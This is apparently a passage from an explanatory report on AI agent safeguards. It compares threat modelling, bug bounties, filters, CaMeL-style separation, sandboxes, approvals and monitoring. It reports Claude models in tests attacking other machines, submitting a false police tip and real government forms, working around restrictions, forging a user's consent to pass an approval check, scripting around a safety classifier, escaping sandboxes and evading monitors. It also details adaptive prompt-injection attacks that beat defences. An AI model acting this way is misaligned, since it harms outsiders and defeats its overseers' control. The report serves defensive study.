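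The September review also found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible. The model tried eight times to leave the exercise, failed, and then attacked someone else's machine. The designers had assumed that the task would always have a solution and provided no working way to give up.

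Anthropic's audits before release did not predict these incidents. The company had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within its limits. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from a single scenario, so the danger depended more on the situation than on chance. More runs of the existing tests might therefore not have helped much.

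Anthropic now asks its test partners to follow rules much like the controls that threat modelling would have identified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells partners to verify the isolation before each test, confirm that every task has a solution, and monitor runs with software that can stop them. It also says that prompts should give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, the model may doubt everything else it sees, whereas an instruction still applies even if the model can get online.

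Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence and had mostly not monitored third-party tests. Isolation would not have been enough in every case, because the UK AI Security Institute also saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions in a separate test that deliberately allowed internet access.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic then widened its search beyond hacking tests and published more cases on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round restrictions on data, and evading limits in Claude's own web-reading tool. The company considers them much less severe than the break-ins.

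Most of the incidents were cases of what Anthropic calls "persistence". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* gives the example of an unreleased model that had to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version would not open, or closed by accident, the model submitted the real form on the government's website, several times in the same evaluation. Designers who rely on error messages to stop an agent have to consider that it may try to work around them.

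The police case had a different cause. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and Claude submitted one saying it had seen someone who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Claude may not have broken any explicit rule, unless a false tip counts as destructive.

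A threat model could easily have listed this path. A team that considered only its own assets would have missed it, because the people harmed would have been outsiders, but anyone who asked what an agent can do to the owner of a random web page would soon have thought of forms. A tool that can read pages but not submit anything was also available, and it would have been a better control than instructions because it would have prevented the tip whatever they left out.

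The Philadelphia police website marked Claude's false homicide tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. A bug bounty would not have shortened the delay, since there was no flaw for a hunter to exploit and the police didn't know that an AI had sent the tip.

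Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It also built tools to detect and block such actions. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the tools stopped every reported case when Anthropic tested them. This test was necessary, but it is weak evidence of how the tools will perform on new cases, because Anthropic already knew what they had to catch.

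### Cases missing from the record

Victims often don't notice these incidents. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the break-in. The Philadelphia police found the tip only after Anthropic told them about it. Hugging Face, which caught its intruder, is the exception. The public record therefore depends mostly on whether AI companies search their own logs, how well they search and whether they publish what they find. Anthropic began searching only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, and Anthropic's first search missed one.

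Incident counts partly reflect how openly companies report them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post. This difference does not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often, because a company that published nothing would have no incidents in this count. METR also selected only the most interesting cheating attempts from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 successful ones. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that AI developers still have no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, and an expert quoted in Mint suspects that other incidents remain undetected or undisclosed.

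Public records also list flaws alongside incidents that caused harm. The OECD's incident monitor includes the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, which happened, and the Oasis findings (*Claude AI Vulnerabilities Enable Silent Data Theft and Malicious Redirects*, 2026), which describe an attack that TechRadar calls theoretical. Piao and colleagues had a related difficulty when they compared vendors' policies with incidents that journalists had reported.

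The most important missing cases are those that a safeguard prevented. If a team reads about EchoLeak and avoids the same theft by stopping its assistant from loading outside links, no database records the success. If a hunter reports a flaw and the company quietly fixes it, that may leave no trace either. Incidents can show that a threat model was incomplete or that nobody acted on it, but they can't show how often threat modelling or bounties worked.

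Companies could correct some of this by publishing what their monitors block as well as what gets through. For its September review, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer examination and found no other case as severe as the four it already knew about. If a company published such totals every quarter, along with how many dangerous actions it had stopped and which controls had stopped them, outsiders would have their first regular evidence of harm prevented.

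## How the two compare with other safeguards

Threat modelling and bug bounties find weaknesses, while most other safeguards block or detect attacks. A filter can stop a hostile email that nobody has reported, but a bounty programme prevents no hijackings until the company acts on the reports. A fair comparison would give similar teams equal budgets to spend on different safeguards, then count the successful attacks on each team's product. Researchers have mostly tested the blocking measures in isolation, on simulated tasks.

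### Bounty hunters and an automated attacker

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 comes close to a direct comparison, but only of two ways to find weaknesses. In a one-week bounty hosted by Gray Swan, expert red teamers competed for prizes by hijacking agents in 11 new scenarios, without knowing which model they faced. Anthropic also tested its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that practises on earlier models and then gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows how often attempts succeeded without the filters that protect Anthropic's products.

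| Model | Task | Bounty hunters | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Coding | 0.1% | 0.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Operating a desktop computer | 0.07% | 2.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 0.41% | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Operating a desktop computer | 0.07% | 7.14% |

Shade did better in every row, but the comparison favours it. The two tests used different scenarios, and Shade had already practised on the ones it faced. Each red teamer could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, which lowers the bounty's success rate. The table shows that a low success rate in a bounty is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it doesn't prove that software attacks better than people.

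Shade's own success rates were also a poor guide, because they depended heavily on which version was used. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 coding scenarios, its success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the older version, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the stronger test much harsher than real life, because a criminal can't train on the target's exact set-up and risks detection with every attempt.

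Automated red teaming lets a developer repeat thousands of attacks on every new model before release, which a bounty can't do. But Shade attacks only the scenarios that somebody has written, and deciding which scenarios to write is a form of threat modelling. If nobody thinks of an assistant leaking mail through image links, Shade won't test for it.

### Safety training and filters against attackers who adapt

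Developers also try to make the model resist hostile text, or put a filter in front of it. Adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study that Willison summarised. The study explains how each type of defence failed. The researchers' automated attacks repeatedly proposed hostile texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts.

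Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell where it came from. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack.

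Nasr and colleagues also attacked four filters that flag suspicious text. They beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Their software could see each filter's confidence score, which a stranger writing to the email assistant usually can't. However, one of the successful texts would have been hard for any filter to catch. It told the agent that a new company policy required staff to log each change to the calendar by deleting a tracking file. This reads like an ordinary office rule, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of genuine mail.

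MELON, a cleverer defence, runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tools' output, not the user. An attacker who knew this could add a line telling the model to ignore the hostile instruction whenever its task was to summarise, so that the second run wouldn't make the same call. The attack then worked 95% of the time. It worked 76% of the time even when the attacking software had no information about MELON.

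The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a subset of the tests, the contestants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because only one of the hundreds of contestants had to succeed in each case. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attacks.

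Tests with fixed attacks remain common. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. On a set of cases chosen because attacks often worked, about 44% still succeeded with general chat-safety filters in place. Adding security instructions to the prompt worked much better, cutting the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than that, since prompt-based defences such as Spotlighting also looked strong until somebody designed an attack against them.

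No model in these tests refused outright in more than 1% of runs, so an agent that resists an attack will usually carry on with its work. A company that wants to block an attacker after the first failed attempt can't rely on the agent to report that attempt.

### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

The alternative is to assume the model will sometimes obey a stranger and to design the software so that this does less harm. CaMeL, a 2025 design that the Frontier Model Forum recommends as an example, uses two models. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to find the dates of the March workshop and send them to Daniel.

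1. A planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but no files or emails. It writes a short program that searches the files, has the second model extract the dates, and sends them to Daniel.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. The reading model, which has no tools, receives the file and returns the dates.
3. Before each tool call, the software checks labels that record where every value came from and who may see it. It refuses any call that breaks the company's policy.

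Hidden text in the file can make the reading model return the wrong dates, but it can't add a step that emails the file to a stranger, because the planning model finished writing the program before the file was opened.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded in CaMeL's original test. The defended agent completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens.

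The drop in completed tasks looks larger in a newer test. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gave 112 professional tasks to teams of agents in which one agent delegates work to others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. A request such as "do whatever Anna asks for in her email" can't be planned in advance. Some agents also made a new kind of mistake. When a helper couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, the finished plan used it anyway.

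Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's protection. They used CaMeL in three agents, one that read a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and one that coordinated the other two. A hostile instruction in the database did no harm in the first agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator then put the summary, including the hostile text, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

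The improved version, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data through separate channels. Across five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the test couldn't show any benefit for that model. A threat model that shows each agent as a separate component, with a trust boundary between them, would have revealed the gap without an experiment.

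CaMeL doesn't stop every attack made through a stranger's text. The email assistant's summary could still repeat a false claim that a supplier's bank details have changed, because this needs no extra tool call. CaMeL also labels whatever the user types as trustworthy, so the labels fail when a user pastes a stranger's text into the chat.

Other designs give up some certainty to finish more tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) has one agent explore the untrusted material and pass short hints to another that acts. A company can allow longer hints to complete more tasks, but more attacks then succeed, and the design offers no formal guarantee. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that such designs are worthwhile even when a model or a person still makes some decisions, because the decision-maker chooses between a few narrow options instead of reading whatever the attacker wrote.

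### Sandboxes, permissions and approvals

Limits on what an agent can reach are easier to add, because the developer doesn't have to rebuild the agent. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. Narisetty and colleagues report that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They point out that researchers have tested such systems mostly on fixed attacks, the same method that made filters look strong. When they ran Progent with a small open model, it cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specially to beat it succeeded 2.6% of the time, no better than the ordinary ones. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because they tried only one attack template on one weak model.

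A company can also split an agent into a reading agent, which handles strangers' text but has no dangerous tools, and an acting agent, which works from the reading agent's summaries. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that this split alone made the agent 323 times harder to hijack, and that no attack succeeded once the reading agent also had to write its summaries in a fixed format. The acting agent didn't follow the hostile instructions, but 63.7% of them still reached those summaries, and the experiments did not include attacks designed to survive the summary.

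Sandboxes are harder to judge from published numbers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These rates measure the models' tendency to escape, not the strength of a normal sandbox. The drop may partly reflect awareness of being tested, since Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than most earlier Claude models.

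A sandbox also has to enclose the right parts, and according to Van hamme and colleagues' analysis, OpenClaw's did not. A threat model would reveal such a gap before a team spent money on the sandbox.

Approval prompts let a person stop harmful actions that no fixed rule covers. They work only if the person pays attention, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study let a planted dangerous command through. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through may create an illusion of oversight. Claude Code now defaults to "auto mode", in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews risky tool calls.

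Software can also accept an approval that nobody gave. Anthropic describes a case in which a copy of Fable 5.1 used by its staff tried to run a destructive operation that required the user's explicit consent. The model passed the check by supplying a made-up quotation in which the user agreed. STRIDE would class this as spoofing. A reviewer who asked how the check could distinguish the user's words from the agent's would probably have found the weakness.

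### Monitoring and outside assessors

Anthropic found the forged approval afterwards, through an automated search of its internal traffic. The search found that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Reviewing logs can't undo a deletion, but it can reveal a pattern that no single incident would show. In one case, while auto mode's classifier was out of service, a near-final version of the model wrote a script to run commands without the classifier during future outages. In several other cases, auto mode blocked the action as it happened.

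When a monitor raises no alerts, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have evaded the monitor. Anthropic searched for long-term deception by Fable 5.1 and found none, but in some tests the underlying model evaded monitors better than any other model tested while carrying out a hidden task. Anthropic also found that the model can control the text of its own reasoning more reliably, which the company calls weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor.

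Outside assessors, unlike bounty hunters, can test systems that the public can't reach. One of Anthropic's partners let Fable 5.1 submit code from inside a sandbox to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model sent code that made the compiler fetch files the model shouldn't have had access to. When the partner looked back, it found that Fable 5 had used the same trick. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal evaluations had missed the problem and says its automated audit still has limited coverage of long tasks and teams of agents.

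Assessors' time and access limit what they can find. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the firm Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's published assessment of the model's abilities relies partly on results that Anthropic supplied, and he suspects that METR doesn't get to run many tests. Confidentiality is another limit, as Anthropic mentions two more observations by outside partners that it can't describe without a third party's approval.

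The table compares the measures, using results from simulated tests unless the entry names a real setting.

| Measure | What it finds or stops | When it acts | Main measurement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Routes to harm in the design | Before release and after each change | Student teams using STRIDE found 36% of the applicable threats | Dangers nobody thinks of; how often a model obeys hostile text |
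| Bug bounty | Attacks that outsiders can demonstrate | Mostly after release | At Google, reports of the most sensitive flaws rose by 3 a month after a reward increase | Accidents, internal systems and anything the rules exclude |
| Safety training | Hostile text that the model learns to ignore | While the model reads | MetaSecAlign let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones | Wordings unlike those in training |
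| Filters | Text or actions that look hostile | Before the model reads or the tool runs | Adaptive attacks beat three of four filters over 90% of the time | Attacks that resemble ordinary business |
| Separation by design | Extra steps that a stranger's text tries to add | While the agent plans and acts | CaMeL cut attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%; in another test it cost 21.6 points of completed tasks | False data, and hostile text that the user pastes in |
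| Least privilege and sandboxes | Actions beyond a fixed limit | When the agent acts | Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% | Harm within the limit, and tools outside the sandbox |
| Approval prompts | Harmful actions that the user notices | Before the action | 13.6% of testers refused a planted command | Inattentive users and forged approvals |
| Monitoring | Suspicious behaviour | During or after the action | At Anthropic, a log search found Fable 5.1 evading restrictions in under 0.01% of outputs | Behaviour that looks normal |
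| Automated red teaming | Wordings that beat a known scenario | Before each release | Attack success against Opus 5 was 2.7% or 90.9%, depending on the attacker | Scenarios nobody has written |
| Outside assessors | Flaws in systems closed to the public | Mostly before release | One found a sandbox escape in thousands of trials | Whatever their time and access don't cover |

### Two layers that each stop 90%

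Every measure in the table misses something, so companies combine them. Suppose the email assistant's model resists 90% of hostile emails, and a filter tested by itself also catches 90%. (These numbers are invented.) Of 1,000 hostile emails, 100 get past the model. The number that get past both depends on how the filter does with those 100:

share past both = share past the model × share of those that also get past the filter

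Suppose an agent has two layers of protection, the second of which is a filter, and each stops 90% of malicious emails when tested alone. Of 1,000 malicious emails, 100 get past the first layer. If the layers fail independently, the filter catches 90 of those and 10 get through, or 1% of the total. If they fail on the same emails, the filter catches none of the 100 and 10% get through. If they never fail on the same email, nothing gets through. Each layer's own test result is 90% in all three cases, but an attacker who sends 20 independent emails has an 18% chance of at least one success if 1% get through, and an 88% chance if 10% do.

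Anthropic describes two such layers in its products. Probes inspect what the tools return before the model acts on it, and a classifier checks the actions the model then tries to take. The company says an attack would have to "defeat both independently to succeed". An attack does have to defeat both, but its chances of beating each may be related. Anthropic's figures for the stronger version of Shade suggest the overlap between the model and the probes can be large.

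| Model | Attacks past the model alone | Attacks past the model with probes | Share that the probes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

Without probes, attackers hijacked Opus 5 almost five times as often as Sonnet 5, but with probes the rates were nearly equal. This is probably because Sonnet 5 already resisted the obvious attacks that the probes catch. The probes may also work less well with some models than with others, so the table doesn't prove that the probes and the model's own resistance stop the same attacks. A company that multiplied Sonnet 5's 19.47% success rate without probes by the 20% of attacks that got past the probes on Opus 5 would expect about 4% of attacks to succeed with probes, a quarter of the measured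 rate.

The benefit shrinks further when an attacker can keep trying. With 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade beat Opus 5 at least once in all 40 scenarios, with or without probes. But in a browser test where Anthropic used both the probes and the classifier for actions, none of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 29 without these safeguards. The attackers had developed their texts against the older Opus 4.7, though, so nobody had adapted them to the safeguards.

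One safeguard can weaken another. Anthropic has a filter that passes requests resembling a cyberattack from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger Shade test, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Part of the difference may be because the filter diverts the most dangerous-looking requests. On Gray Swan's broader benchmark, the two routes were about equally safe. But an attacker who can trigger the filter on purpose can choose which model reads the hostile text.

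A threat model helps a team predict which safeguards would fail to the same attack before it buys another. For each safeguard, the team writes down what it examines and what would make it fail. The email assistant's model and its filter both read the stranger's wording, so an instruction disguised as an office rule may get past both. A user who approves outgoing mail also judges partly by wording, but the list of approved recipients does not depend on it. A second filter would therefore add much less protection against theft than the list, even if the filter scored 99% in its own test. The same exercise would show the path to the older model on the diagram and prompt somebody to ask who can send text along it.

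Bounty reports can then show whether the prediction was right. A hijacking that works on the finished product has passed every layer. If most valid reports use the same disguise, the team has found the weakness that its layers share. But these reports don't show how many attacks beat one layer and failed at the next. To measure that, a company could run a bounty with its filters off, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 5, and replay the successful attacks with the filters on. The share that still works is the number missing from the calculation above.

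### Whether bounties find anything new

A sceptic could argue that bounties for AI agents mostly confirm a known weakness. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports, so another successful injection adds little new information. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on models with prompt-based defences and the types that worked on models without them. Software can now produce such attacks in bulk, and OpenAI's GPT-Red did so more successfully than human contestants. On this view, a company would do better to spend the money restricting its agent's tools.

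The case for bounties is that outsiders try things the company's own staff don't. The contestants who attacked the 12 defences succeeded where automated search failed, though that was in 2025 and the search software has improved since. Ayush Paul's trick with links exploited a gap in a rule that better wording of an injection would not have exposed. Outsiders also bring different tools. Help Net Security reports that one in six of the bugs a security firm confirmed with Mythos 5.2 had escaped every other leading model it tried. That result concerns flaws in code but suggests that an internal team relying on one model will miss things that hunters with other models could find.

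The two positions concern different kinds of report. GPT-Red's success supports the sceptic's position on reports that reword attacks on known routes, while Paul's discovery supports using a bounty to find new routes. How far each position applies to a company depends on how many of its reports fall into each group, which it can find out by comparing them with its threat model.

Suppose the email assistant's maker receives 40 valid reports in a year and checks each against the threat model as it stood when the report arrived. If 38 describe attack routes already in the model, the bounty is mainly confirming risks that the company had accepted or failed to fix, and more hunters would add little. If 10 describe routes the team had overlooked, the team should look for what those 10 have in common. The company should also count reports it rejected as out of scope, because rules that exclude unfamiliar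 kinds of harm would bias the count towards known routes.
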